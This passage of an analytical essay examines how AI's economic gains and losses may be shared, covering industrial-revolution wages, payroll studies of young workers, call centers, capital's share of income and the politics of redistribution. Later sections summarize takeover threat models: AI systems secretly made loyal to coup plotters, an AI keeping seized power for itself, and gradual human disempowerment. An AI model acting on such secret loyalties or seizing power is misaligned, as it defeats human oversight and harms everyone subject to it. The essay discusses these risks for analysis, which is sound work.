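*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) gives the best-known account. It is named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46% but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%. Allen argues that new technology made capital scarce and therefore more profitable. Factory owners invested much of their profit, and once there was enough capital, wages began to keep up with output.

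Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks this exaggerates the divide. By his calculation, output per worker rose only 38% or 39% between 1780 and 1840. Estimates of real wage growth over the same period are 12%, 18%, 35% and 46.5%, depending on the data used. On the lowest estimate, wages grew far less than output per worker, and on the highest they grew more.

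Crafts doesn't favor the high estimates, but he finds that workers' share of national income held up even on the low ones. He puts it at about 60% in 1860, compared with 44% in Allen's figures. The difference arises because wages rose slowly relative to the prices of what workers bought, such as food, but faster relative to the prices of what Britain produced. Cotton cloth and other British exports were becoming much cheaper, so part of the gain from mechanization presumably went to the foreigners who bought them. Profits took a growing share of British income, but mainly from landowners.

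Estimates differ even on which decades were bad for wages. Allen finds no growth in real wages between 1800 and 1830. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses a different series, in which wages stagnate during the eighteenth century and rise sharply after 1800. It attributes the stagnation to rapid population growth, which left more people working the same amount of land, rather than to owners of capital taking the gains. If this is right, the episode is a weaker warning about new technology than it first appears. But AI that can do people's jobs would add workers to the economy much as population growth did, and probably a lot faster.

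Historians agree that handloom weavers first gained from mechanization and then lost from it. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, which created so much work for weavers that the last two decades of the eighteenth century were a golden age for the trade. Then power looms arrived. Handloom weavers earned about twice as much as factory workers in 1806 but 25% less by 1820, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that the weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Factories were hiring too slowly to take many of them, and factory conditions put others off. Handloom weavers outnumbered cotton factory workers until 1833.

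Even on the lowest of these estimates for Britain, average real wages were slightly higher in 1840 than in 1780, so none of them supports the claim by one of Barak's commenters that wages took a century to recover from mechanization. But a rise of 12% in 60 years is very little over a working life, and the weavers did much worse than the average. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 was 54 in 1840, when by Allen's account wages were only starting to catch up. The great-grandchildren of weavers and mill owners could both expect a better life than either family had in 1806. Their outcomes were correlated in the way Barak describes, but those gains came too late for the weavers of 1806.

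AI might shorten the wait. Barak thinks it could compress centuries of progress into decades, and he points out that public opinion has more influence now than factory workers' opinions had then. The history supports his second point. Acemoglu and Johnson note that fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and that workers had no legal right to bargain collectively.

They also argue that workers shared in the later growth partly because industry created new tasks that employers had to pay people to do. AGI might do the new tasks too. The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, but by 1821 he had seen the problem. He wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labour". Falling prices wouldn't solve this by themselves, since a person with no income can't buy even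 very cheap food. The industrial revolution is good evidence that technology can make ordinary people many times richer, but much weaker evidence that they would get richer without wages.

### Land, homes and status

Alexander's $2.5 million also has to buy about 100 times what $25,000 buys now. It could buy that much more medicine or furniture, but there will not be 100 times as many houses by the beach. If the price of a $500,000 house grows as much as the economy, the house will cost $50 million, and the $2.5 million will cover 5% of it, the same share that $25,000 covers today.

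Other people's gains can even leave someone worse off. Suppose a tenant earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,000 in rent. If all incomes and rents rise tenfold and other prices stay the same, the tenant keeps the apartment and has ten times as much to spend on everything else. But if the tenant's income only doubles, to $6,000, and richer neighbors bid the rent up to $10,000, the tenant has to leave, even though income statistics would record a gain.

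But scarce things don't always become more expensive as an economy grows. Farmland was the obvious scarce good in industrial Britain, yet Allen finds that its rent rose only slowly and its share of national income declined. Bouscasse and colleagues explain that steam power reduced the land needed to produce energy, which made land less and less important. AI might similarly ease the scarcity of city housing, for example by making it cheaper to build upward or easier to live far from work. However, some scarcity comes from laws that better technology doesn't remove, like the building rules Barak complains about in San Francisco.

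Status is harder to make plentiful. Alexander acknowledges that inequality could become permanent after AGI, and that people might resent a neighbor whose moon will always be 20% bigger than theirs. He answers that wealth is only one kind of status. Jeff Bezos, Dolly Parton and Malala Yousafzai are all admired for different things, and people who care about different kinds of status can each do well in their own. This helps people's pride more than their chances of getting the housing they want, because a house by the beach still goes to the highest bidder.

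## How gains and losses differ between people while AI spreads

Britain's handloom weavers lost their livelihoods during decades when the average worker became slightly better off. Economists can now use payroll records to look for similar splits almost as they happen. The clearest so far is between young and experienced workers.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in 2025 and since extended to June 2026. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers each month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Software development is in the most exposed group and cleaning in the least.

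The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and even the group of jobs most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew about 10%.

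Few of these young people lost a job. Workers left jobs exposed to AI less often than before, but employers hired fewer beginners to replace those who did leave. The way people use AI also seems to matter. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to the chatbot Claude. In occupations where users mostly work alongside it, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. Older workers may have fared better because AI has learned much of what textbooks teach but less of what people pick up on the job.

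Government records show a similar pattern. In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) examined employment among 22- to 24-year-olds by industry and state. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, their employment fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries.

The same thing may be happening in Europe. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below trend than at firms that hadn't adopted AI. The whole gap came from reduced hiring at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which employ too few people to affect Danish employment as a whole. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues,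 in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, although firms that use AI heavily had about as many staff as other firms.

The effect on pay is less clear. Neither the ADP data nor the Danish data show much change, though the ADP figures leave out bonuses and overtime. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse, with no effect on employment but real wage growth 6.7% lower in occupations that use AI heavily. Wage growth was 10.7% lower for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and did not change significantly for top earners. The two results are hard to reconcile, but both show some workers falling behind while others in the same economy don't.

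Some people have gained directly from AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Roughly 6% had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. But 3% of the sample is fewer than 40 people, and asking about lost jobs could not capture the main effect in the payroll data, which is that some graduates were never hired.

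### How much of the gap is due to AI

If something other than AI caused the gap, the gap is weak evidence of how AI's gains and losses will fall. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute it to interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but they rely on public events and a large set of job advertisements. Advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, just as the Federal Reserve began its sharpest rate increases in 40 years. Nearly half of the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023, when few firms could have reorganized around a chatbot.

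They also point out that a general hiring freeze can look as if it hit young workers hardest. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or fired for a year. Everyone gets a year older, so there are no 22-year-olds and the 22-to-25 group has shrunk by a quarter. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

The newer data weaken the interest-rate explanation. The gap kept widening after rates stabilized and then fell. Young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and this figure barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Tucker estimates that rate changes could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

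Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the 18 points to 9. This may be because graduates who studied through the pandemic learned less, or because the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the sort of knowledge that degrees teach. *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports that the share of 22- to 25-year-olds with a job has fallen among people with and without degrees, and if anything slightly more among those without. That suggests a cause affecting young people in general, especially since call centers and data entry together employed only about 3% of workers that age.

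National surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell 13 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP sample, but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, too small a drop to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the relative falls were 23 and 21 points. According to Brookings, one 2025 study of another national survey found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations. There is therefore fairly good evidence that young people have fallen behind in white-collar work, but much weaker evidence that they have fallen behind across the whole economy.

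AI probably explains some, but not all, of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds. The economists Rodgers and Kassens attributed about a third of it to growing demand for AI-related skills, Higher Ed Dive reports. The rest would presumably have happened anyway, in what they call a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, where companies keep the workers they have and hire few new ones.

### Call centers in different countries

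Call centers have given many people in poorer countries their first office job, and chatbots can already answer a lot of the calls. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarterly readings, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call center employment tracked other office work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing.

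The Philippines, one of the main hubs for contact centers, is still hiring. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's contact centers and related services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growing nearly 4% to 1.68 million. Mzekandaba's *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (2026) reports that South Africa's business services industry added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in its 2025/26 financial year, its best result since 2018.

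Both sets of numbers can be right, because a worldwide total can fall while some countries grow. AI may be helping those countries. Emma Harrington, an economist quoted by Fortune, suggests that AI makes labor easier to trade across borders by lowering language barriers. An early AI translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. If the same is happening with phone calls, an agent in Manila could gain work that an agent in Ohio loses, and their outcomes would be negatively correlated.

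Total employment in Philippine outsourcing doesn't show AI's effect on jobs. The Straits Times notes that firms can cut some positions while adding others, and that hiring might have been stronger without automation. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* reports that the industry's association has lowered its 2028 forecast from 2.5 million workers across all outsourced services to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, compared with 1.90 million in 2025. But the old target may have been too ambitious, and American proposals to discourage offshoring could also slow hiring.

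Some losses don't appear in the totals. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without formally ending their employment. Former employees accuse the company TTEC of doing this to at least 1,500 people after an American client reportedly canceled its contract.

Workers who leave also fare differently from one another. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, about 11% of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Two agents from the same office could end up in either group, so a country's average leaves out much of the risk to individual workers.

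### Access to AI and what people do with it

Some people can also gain more than others because they have better AI. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

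Moonshot's customers would then wait longer for each improvement than customers of an American lab. The delay would make their benefits less equal, but it would do little to change the risks they share. If an American lab lost control of a dangerous AI, getting chatbot improvements later would not make people in Beijing any safer.

Not everyone gains in places where AI is used more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped American states by Claude use relative to the size of the workforce. In the states with the highest use, employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell about 19%, and the fall was smallest in the states with the lowest use. The groups of states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

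Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 show that people with similar tools can also get very different results depending on the setting. In Sierra Leone, teachers led classes in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. That is enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The strongest students gained most, so the gaps between classmates widened.

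In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low found that students in 18 Tennessee middle schools made small gains using Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy alone, and students seldom used the tutor. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

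The trials also differed in the students' ages, the subjects and the outcome measured (a final grade or a math test), so they don't show that AI tutors help students in poor countries and hurt those in rich ones. The teachers' role in Sierra Leone may have mattered more than the country. If so, who benefits from a tutor will depend partly on who has a teacher to guide its use, even if the software is free.

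The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which an AI assistant helped customer support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced workers benefited more than the others. So the same kind of technology can narrow gaps among people who have a job while making it harder for others to get one.

### Why comparisons between groups miss shared effects

Nearly all of these studies compare one group with another, such as exposed workers with less exposed ones. This usefully removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as a recession. But if AI itself raises or lowers everyone's employment, the comparison removes that shared effect too. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem. In a simple model, the change in a group's employment is *a* + *b* × exposure, where *a* is the same for everybody. Comparing groups gives an estimate of *b*, but not of how much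 of *a* is due to AI. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the missing part by combining comparisons between groups with evidence on how whole economies change over time.

In the ADP data, employment of young workers fell 11% in jobs exposed to AI and grew 10% in the others. If employment in both groups of jobs would have changed by the same percentage without AI, then AI's effect on each group depends on that percentage, which nobody observed.

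| Change in both groups without AI | AI's effect on exposed jobs | AI's effect on other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% growth | −29% | −12% |
| 10% growth | −19% | None |
| No change | −11% | +10% |
| 11% fall | None | +24% |

The shortfall is 19% in every row, even though AI hurts all young workers in the top row and none in the bottom row. There is some evidence for a case like the bottom row. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in a national survey that young people in exposed jobs had fallen behind by about an eighth, after subtracting the equivalent change for older workers, although the number of them in work had hardly changed.

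Effects can also spread from one group to the other. A reader of EIG's article suggested that a graduate who can't find office work may take a job that would have gone to someone without a degree. AI has then hurt the non-graduate too, and a study that treats non-graduates as unaffected will underestimate the damage. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which examines an AI tool for writing cover letters, similarly distinguishes the tool's effect on the applicant who has it from its effect on the whole market. If every applicant sends a polished letter, employers may stop paying attention to letters, and nobody gains from the tool.

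Even a perfect measurement of AI's effect on every person would not reveal the correlation ρ, because ρ depends on many possible futures and the data come from only one. If everyone in the ADP sample had prospered equally since 2022, they could all still lose their jobs in 2030. The studies can show that individual risk is already substantial. They provide much less evidence about the size of the common risk, which could be large enough to keep ρ high despite the differences between a 24-year-old and a 45-year-old today.

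### If the transition is short

The present gaps between workers may not last. Knowledge that AI hasn't yet picked up seems to protect experienced workers. If AI learns it, they could become as replaceable as beginners, and the gap might close because experienced workers end up worse off. Once AI can do nearly all work, a person's occupation may matter very little, and the outcome would depend on who still receives an income and why.

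An optimist can argue that today's differences in who gains and who loses are temporary. If the transition takes five years and ends in broad prosperity, someone who is 25 now and lives to 85 would spend one twelfth of their remaining years in it. Even a modest share of a vastly richer economy could more than make up for five years of lost wages. Barak hopes that progress will be much faster than in the industrial revolution, which supports this view.

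But for someone spending $3,000 a month, the $25,000 in Scott Alexander's example would last a little over eight months of those five years. A person who sells a home or leaves school to get by may not recover the loss, and a worker who falls ill without money for treatment may die before the prosperity arrives. A short transition lowers the average loss, but it can still ruin people whose money runs out before it ends.

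The transition may not be short. By June 2026 the gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs had been growing for three and a half years, while total employment was still rising. Someone who was 22 when ChatGPT came out was 25 or 26 by then. The Straits Times warns that if AI takes over the simple tasks that recruits learn from, employers may keep demanding experienced workers while training fewer recruits.

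How much a missed first job matters depends on how soon AI replaces most work. If AI soon does nearly everything, experience will lose most of its value, and people who never got any will have missed little besides the pay. If AI instead keeps improving for 20 years without replacing most work, as the MIRI employee feared, someone shut out at 22 could trail slightly older colleagues for much of their career.

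## Whether owners and rulers could fare differently from everyone else

Once AI can do nearly all the work people do, a person's age and experience will matter much less than what they own. Whoever owns the data centers and robots would receive most of the income, and everyone else would depend on what the owners or the government passed on to them. People in the AI industry talk about escaping the "permanent underclass", and this dependence is the serious version of that idea.

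If owners and rulers fare differently from everyone else, ordinary people might hold a tiny share of a huge economy and still live better than they do now, or they might end up poorer. Economics alone can support the claim that their share would be tiny, but the claim that they would be poorer also needs an argument about politics.

### How labor could lose its share of income

The economic argument depends on how easily machines can replace workers. When owners build more tools than workers can use, the return on each tool falls and wages rise, just as a carpenter gains little from a third hammer. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that this effect has kept inequality in check whenever the rich accumulated capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and anything else productive besides labor. They think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to argue in 2013 that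 inequality tends to keep growing unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt it, but they expect his claim to become true with AI.

Economists measure how easily capital replaces labor with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). In a standard model with *K* units of capital, *L* units of labor and fixed technology,

capital income / labor income = *c* × (*K* / *L*)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where *c* is a constant. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so building more capital lowers capital's share of income. If σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, and labor's share falls toward zero as capital piles up. Suppose workers receive 60% of all income today and the amount of capital per worker then grows 100-fold.

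| σ | Labor's share afterward | Output per worker | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.7 times today's | 2.7 times today's |
| 1 | 60% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 13% | 21 times | 4.6 times |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 1.5% | 41 times | Same as today |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers, is 2, workers' share of income collapses but their wages more than quadruple. When machines are perfect substitutes for workers, wages don't rise, and they can fall if machines keep getting cheaper, because no employer will pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same job.

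Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. But those studies cover machines that need people to run them, so they provide little evidence about machines that don't. Labor's share of income can collapse even if some jobs remain, provided buyers accept a machine-made alternative to nearly everything. But if buyers spend more and more of their money on human nurses, teachers and musicians as other things get cheaper, labor could keep a large share.

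In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht questions whether labor's share of income would go to zero. Albrecht also complains of losing track of the argument because it involves so many separate issues, including how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays a tax.

### How fortunes could drift apart

If income comes mostly from capital, it will be distributed roughly as capital is, and capital is much more concentrated than wages. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest figure recorded for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

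About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of Americans hold around half of their wealth in real estate, and an ordinary house in Kansas City does not help build robots. Many of the fastest-growing companies are also private, which keeps most small investors out. SpaceX did not sell shares to the public until June 2026. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) reports that the share price made Elon Musk the first dollar trillionaire.

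Differences in saving and returns would then widen the gap. Suppose the richest families own 10% of all wealth, earn 15% a year and reinvest four fifths of it, so that their wealth grows 12% a year. Everyone else earns 12% and reinvests two thirds, so their wealth grows 8%. If *s* is the rich families' share of wealth, then after *t* years

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (0.10 / 0.90) × (1.12 / 1.08)^*t*.

Their share reaches about 25% after 30 years, 50% after 60 years and 81% after a century. By then everyone else's wealth has grown about 2,200-fold, so on average they are not poor. But a family that started with nothing still has nothing, unless it can save from wages or someone gives it money.

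People who start out equal could also become unequal in wealth. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander imagines that everyone receives $50,000 a year from the government while investments briefly grow 1,000-fold a year. A year later, someone who invested half of the first payment has $25 million from it, while a friend who spent it all has only the next $50,000.

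The income gap between countries could stop closing too. Over roughly the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers whom imported machines and methods could make more productive. If machines no longer need workers, a country with many workers and little capital has nothing special to offer investors. Natural resources would help some countries, but they bring in only about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel write that, to a first approximation, each country's income per person would stay in proportion to the capital per person it started with.

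### Why governments might stop sharing

None of this has to make anyone poor if governments tax the owners and pay everyone else. The political argument is that governments would have less reason to do so. Since the industrial revolution, a government that wanted a strong economy has needed educated workers who were free to move and start businesses. Those workers could also strike, and soldiers could refuse to fire on them. As Alexander summarizes the argument before disputing it, workers' economic importance helped them win democracy, which helped them win a share of the wealth. AI that does their work would remove much of that pressure on governments.

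Oil states offer a rough comparison. Norway shares its oil wealth widely, but it was a democracy before it found oil. In many other countries, rulers funded by oil have little need of their people and treat them poorly. Only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies, so most would enter an AI economy without Norway's advantage.

Competition between countries could make matters worse even if leaders mean well. A government that spends a tenth of its income on its people has a tenth less to invest in data centers and robots than a rival that spends nothing on its people. If those investments compound quickly, the generous country could soon become weaker than its rival. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democracies could well become autocratic once neither the economy nor the army needs human labor. It adds that one country or company could turn a temporary lead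 into permanent superiority by claiming unowned resources in the solar system.

Trammell and Patel think that redistribution should get easier if democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start companies, and nobody would need that encouragement in an automated economy. But capital can leave. If one of two countries raises its tax on capital, investors can put all their new money in the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much capital as its neighbor in around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and in less than a year if it earns 100%. They therefore want a global tax on capital, though they admit that countries would find it even harder to agree on one than they do now.

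They also doubt that people without jobs must lose political power. Power can come from being able to do damage as well as from doing useful work, and they think a well-designed system could give ordinary people enough of it to demand a say. One reader, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), found this unconvincing. Threats that endanger human bodies do little to a government that runs mostly on machines. If they did work, rulers would have a reason to want fewer people around, or to watch them more closely.­

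*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI could also let a small group take power outright. Coups have always needed many soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems did the fighting, surveillance and paperwork, the plotters would need only control of those systems, and popular support would hardly matter. A head of government might have that control, and so might the leaders of an AI company far ahead of its rivals, or someone who had secretly made the systems loyal to him or her.

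Much then depends on whose orders the AI follows. Alexander suggests that the White House ask AI companies to have their models follow the government's instructions over the company's when the two conflict. That would make it harder for a company to seize power, but could make it easier for a president.

### When AI serves people in general

Many people could lose even if nobody seizes power and AI systems try to promote human wellbeing. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that somebody has to decide how to add up the wellbeing of different people. They consider an AI that maximizes a quantity based on

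(*c*₁^μ + *c*₂^μ + … + *c*ₙ^μ)^(1/μ),

where each *c* is one person's consumption and μ (mu) sets how much the AI minds inequality. At μ = 1, only the total matters. With two people and 100 units to share, the AI is then indifferent between giving them 50 each and giving one 99 and the other 1. At μ = −1, the equal split scores 25 and the unequal one scores about 1, so the AI strongly prefers equality.

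An AI that maximizes average wellbeing might prefer a small population, while one that maximizes total wellbeing might prefer an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living. Growiec and Prettner compare possible goals and conclude that bad outcomes for many people remain plausible even if AI shares human goals in principle. They don't estimate how many people would lose.

The case where only total consumption matters is also rather extreme. Most people who want to maximize wellbeing think an extra meal does more for a hungry person than for a rich one, and an AI that agreed would distribute consumption much more evenly. The argument is stronger as a warning about who chooses the AI's goals. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide whether to deploy such AI, and think these people seem unusually willing to risk extinction. If these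 leaders also expect to own much of what AI produces, they have more to gain from success than other people do, but no more to lose if everyone dies.

### Whether the winners could stay on top

Fernando Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, thinks today's billionaires would lose their position too. He assumes that AI can do all physical and mental work more cheaply than people. Workers would lose their place first, and a small group of shareholders would collect the profits. But the shareholders would do no work that anyone needs, and their shares would entitle them to income only as long as the state enforced their claims.

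Governments that confiscate wealth now usually harm their own economies, because people invest and work less when they expect to lose what they make. An obedient AI would keep working as before, even if its owners' wealth were confiscated. In a serious war, Borretti argues, a government that wanted a company's factories could take them, and the shareholders would have no army to stop it. Politicians and generals would lose power next. They need sleep and think more slowly than AI, so countries that left more decisions to machines would tend to win conflicts. Eventually, people everywhere would be at the mercy of machines.

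Borretti grants that people might keep productive roles if an economy of people and AI works better than one of AI alone. The claim that the rich have little political power is also questionable. Rich people fund campaigns and own media companies. While AI is making them richer, they could gain influence over the government that might otherwise expropriate them, and some might end up running it.

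*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar outcome without a war or a coup. In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, a coauthor explains that people control governments partly by staffing them, including the police and the army, and partly through revolts and elections. As AI takes over more of this work, each of these sources of control weakens at about the same time as labor's share of income. Owners would lose control as well, because new kinds of assets would appear quickly and AI systems would understand them better than any human investor. The human share of capital could shrink to almost nothing. Even people's preferences might change, because AI would increasingly shape the culture that influences them.

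This could happen without anyone making a terrible decision. A company that kept slow human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a government that kept human analysts would fall behind its rivals. The rich could benefit from every step in this process except the last few.

A coup could go wrong for its leaders in a similar way. A commenter on LessWrong's discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. An AI with goals of its own would then have an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself.

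Owners might lose their advantage even if AI is kind. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that an AI that cares about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. The AI might share everything equally, leaving the people who rushed to build it with no more than anyone else.

### How likely a lasting split is

Alexander's "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty implies that a lasting split between owners or rulers and everyone else is very unlikely. But his Astral Codex Ten post gives little argument for this, and he sounds less confident in another post there, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he writes that if AI goes from ordinary to superintelligent within a year or two, the likely outcome is "oligarchy or extinction". The two statements are consistent if he expects people to prevent such a sudden change, or expects the oligarchs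 to be generous. Otherwise, a lasting split is a good deal more likely than he suggests.

His best argument against a split is about taxes. He thinks it fairly likely that governments will keep control of AI, and that voters will tax great fortunes once they see that the very rich might live forever without working. The tax could work gradually. If the economy grows 10% a year and large fortunes grow 8% after taxes and spending, their share of all wealth falls by half in about 38 years. This is a reason to expect broad prosperity, although it depends on democracy surviving and on owners not moving their capital abroad.

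Alexander also suggests that AI might level out inequality, but he isn't optimistic, because companies and governments prefer AI that obeys them. He raises other possibilities that would make inequality easier to bear without reducing it, such as rich and poor people living on different planets and never meeting. Great fortunes might also shrink as families divide them among many children, but he doubts this would matter much, since some rich people would have few children.

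Borretti and *Gradual Disempowerment* both argue that owners would do very well only for a time. Neither establishes how long that would be, and neither shows that a split is unlikely. The Roman senatorial class also lost its dominance in the West to military rulers, but only after centuries in which senators lived far better than the peasants on their estates. Even a split that ended after 40 years could last the rest of a worker's life.

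Owners' and wage earners' outcomes would move closer together if a split never happened or if it eventually ended, but people's chances of doing well would differ greatly between the two cases. In the opening example, where catastrophe had a 10% chance, broad prosperity 60% and a split 30%, the correlation ρ between an owner's and a wage earner's outcomes was about 0.41. If voters tax the owners and turn the split into broad prosperity, ρ rises to 1 and everyone has a 90% chance of doing well. If the owners eventually lose everything too, ρ also rises to 1 for the people alive by then, but their chance of doing well is only 60%.

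### The dispute over AI 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for avoiding both oligarchy and extinction. The plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China jointly monitor nearly all advanced chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. When AI takes most office jobs, the American government pays every citizen a dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. By about 2040, AI systems control the nuclear weapons and refuse to help with coups, and people have good reason to trust them. Elected leaders still make everyday policy.

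The dispute is about the Epilogue, which describes how people might divide up space. Everyone receives a claim they can sell, so people who were rich before AGI end up controlling much more of the universe than others. The scenario presents a permanent underclass as acceptable because its members would be rich by today's standards. By the definition used so far, this is broad prosperity with very unequal shares, since hardly anyone is worse off than in 2026.

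Critics answer that wealth could affect how long people live. A person gains little from a tenth mansion, but if people can live for as long as they have energy to keep themselves going, someone with 1,000 galaxies might live 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The person with one galaxy would still live for an unimaginably long time and be much better off than poor people today. The critics object that such a large difference would last forever because of how wealth happened to be distributed in one decade.

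They also object to letting people sell their claims. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few businessmen controlled much of the economy. One alternative is to ban such sales, as most countries ban the sale of organs. Another is to hand out only nearby resources at first and leave the rest for later generations to allocate. But if each later round gave everyone an equal claim, people who had many children or copied themselves could collect most of what remained. Trammell and Patel similarly expect that if governments cap inequality, the future could belong to the families with the most children.

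In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one co-author replied that the Epilogue is only a concrete sketch and that people should mostly leave such questions to AI systems wise enough to answer them. The co-author agreed that making AI that wise could be very hard. According to Phenomenal World, international law has long described space as "the province of all mankind", so there is still time to debate the rules.

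The critics' most practical objection is that fear of ending up on the losing side of a permanent split could make a catastrophe that kills everyone more likely. People who believe that whatever they own when AGI arrives will fix their place forever have a strong reason to get rich quickly and to oppose safety measures that might delay their payday.

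## What shared risk does to insurance and public safety nets

People would have less reason to rush for a fortune before AGI arrives if they knew somebody would support them without one. Insurers and governments already support people who fall ill or lose a job, but AI could hurt most contributors at the same time.

### Why pooling works only for individual risk

A fire insurer needs to know roughly how many houses will burn down, not which ones. If it covers many houses and the fires are unrelated, good and bad luck nearly cancel out, so the average loss per house barely changes from year to year.

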